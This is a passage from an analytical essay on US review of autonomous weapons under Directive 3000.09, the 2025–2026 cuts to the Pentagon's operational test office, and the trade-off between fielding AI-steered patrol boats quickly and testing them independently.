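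Under Directive 3000.09, which also contains the retesting rule, the United States requires a special review of some autonomous weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon that needs this review before formal development begins. Before it is fielded, the heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it.

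The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that realistic tests have shown how the weapon performs. The directive exempts several groups of weapons from the senior review, including those that engage only targets an operator has selected and some supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. If a US force armed the patrol boats and an operator chose every target, the boats would not need this review, no matter how much their steering relied on a learned model.

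By July 2026 a Senate panel had also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The cuts to the US test office

The influence of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, comes from overseeing test plans and reporting the results to the defence secretary and Congress, independently of the programmes that buy the weapons. It does not approve weapons itself. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, then defence secretary, ordered the office's staff cut by more than half and said in the order that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

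Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) adds that the order put senior executives on leave, replaced the acting director and ended contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for some of that support back after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. CBS News reported that the office was evaluating more than 230 weapon systems at the time. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the decision was partly a response to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. Their account is weaker evidence of the motive than the order itself.

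A year later, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts. The gap is widest in the fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps. Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not trace a particular accident to the cuts.

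The public also has less access to the office's reports. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026, and that two members of Congress had demanded an explanation. POGO has archived the annual reports and lists of programmes.

Meanwhile, the pressure for speed has grown. In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Around the start of July, Hegseth put one manager in charge of the uncrewed systems portfolio (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). A November memo aimed to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). By December officials were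 working to near-term deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### The case for speed and the case for independent testing

Delay can also lead to deaths. If uncrewed boats could replace crews in mined or contested water, sailors face the risk instead during every month of testing. US weapons take about 12 years on average to arrive, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, and an enemy can change tactics many times in that period. Fielding also supplies evidence that no test range can, such as that from the patrol boats' 1,667 hours a month at sea.

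This argument is stronger the more likely a new release is to be bad. Suppose the patrol fleet now has dangerous failures at the permitted rate of 0.17 a month. A good new release would halve that rate, so delaying it for a month would lead to about 0.08 more failures. A bad release that fails at ten times the permitted rate would cause an extra 1.5 failures in its first month. If a month of tests would reliably catch the bad release, testing prevents more failures than the delay causes whenever the chance of a bad release is above about 5 per cent. If a bad release would otherwise go unnoticed for six months, that threshold falls to about 1 per cent.

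War can strengthen the case for fielding a release early. If delaying the good release by a month would lead to two sailors' deaths, and the bad one would kill one or two people before the navy withdrew it, the navy should probably field the release first and test it in use. That requires a log that captures failures, a way to restore the old release and someone with the authority to order it. Fielding first also transfers risk to kayakers and others who never agreed to take part in a trial.

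The case for independence is separate from the case for more testing. A programme manager whose career depends on delivery has reason to choose easy conditions, count doubtful runs as successes and describe a defect as minor. This can happen without dishonesty; the choice of 72 bright dinghies could have been innocent. Former officials quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine accepted that the cuts might speed up fielding, but warned of losing an independent check. An outside office can also compare programmes and notice when several make the same mistake.

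GAO found that DOT&E staff now oversee systems outside their expertise, which suggests that at least some of the lost capacity was useful. Hegseth's complaint about redundant work would be persuasive if other independent testers covered the same programmes equally well. The military services have their own test agencies, but these report within the services that want the weapons.

GAO recommends involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles and collecting feedback from users as a design changes. It found some of these practices in the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent needs, but largely not in its policies for major weapons and the fast-track programmes. For the patrol boats, an independent tester who joined before training began could have asked for low kayaks in night fog in the first trials, when adding them would have taken a few nights and delayed nothing.
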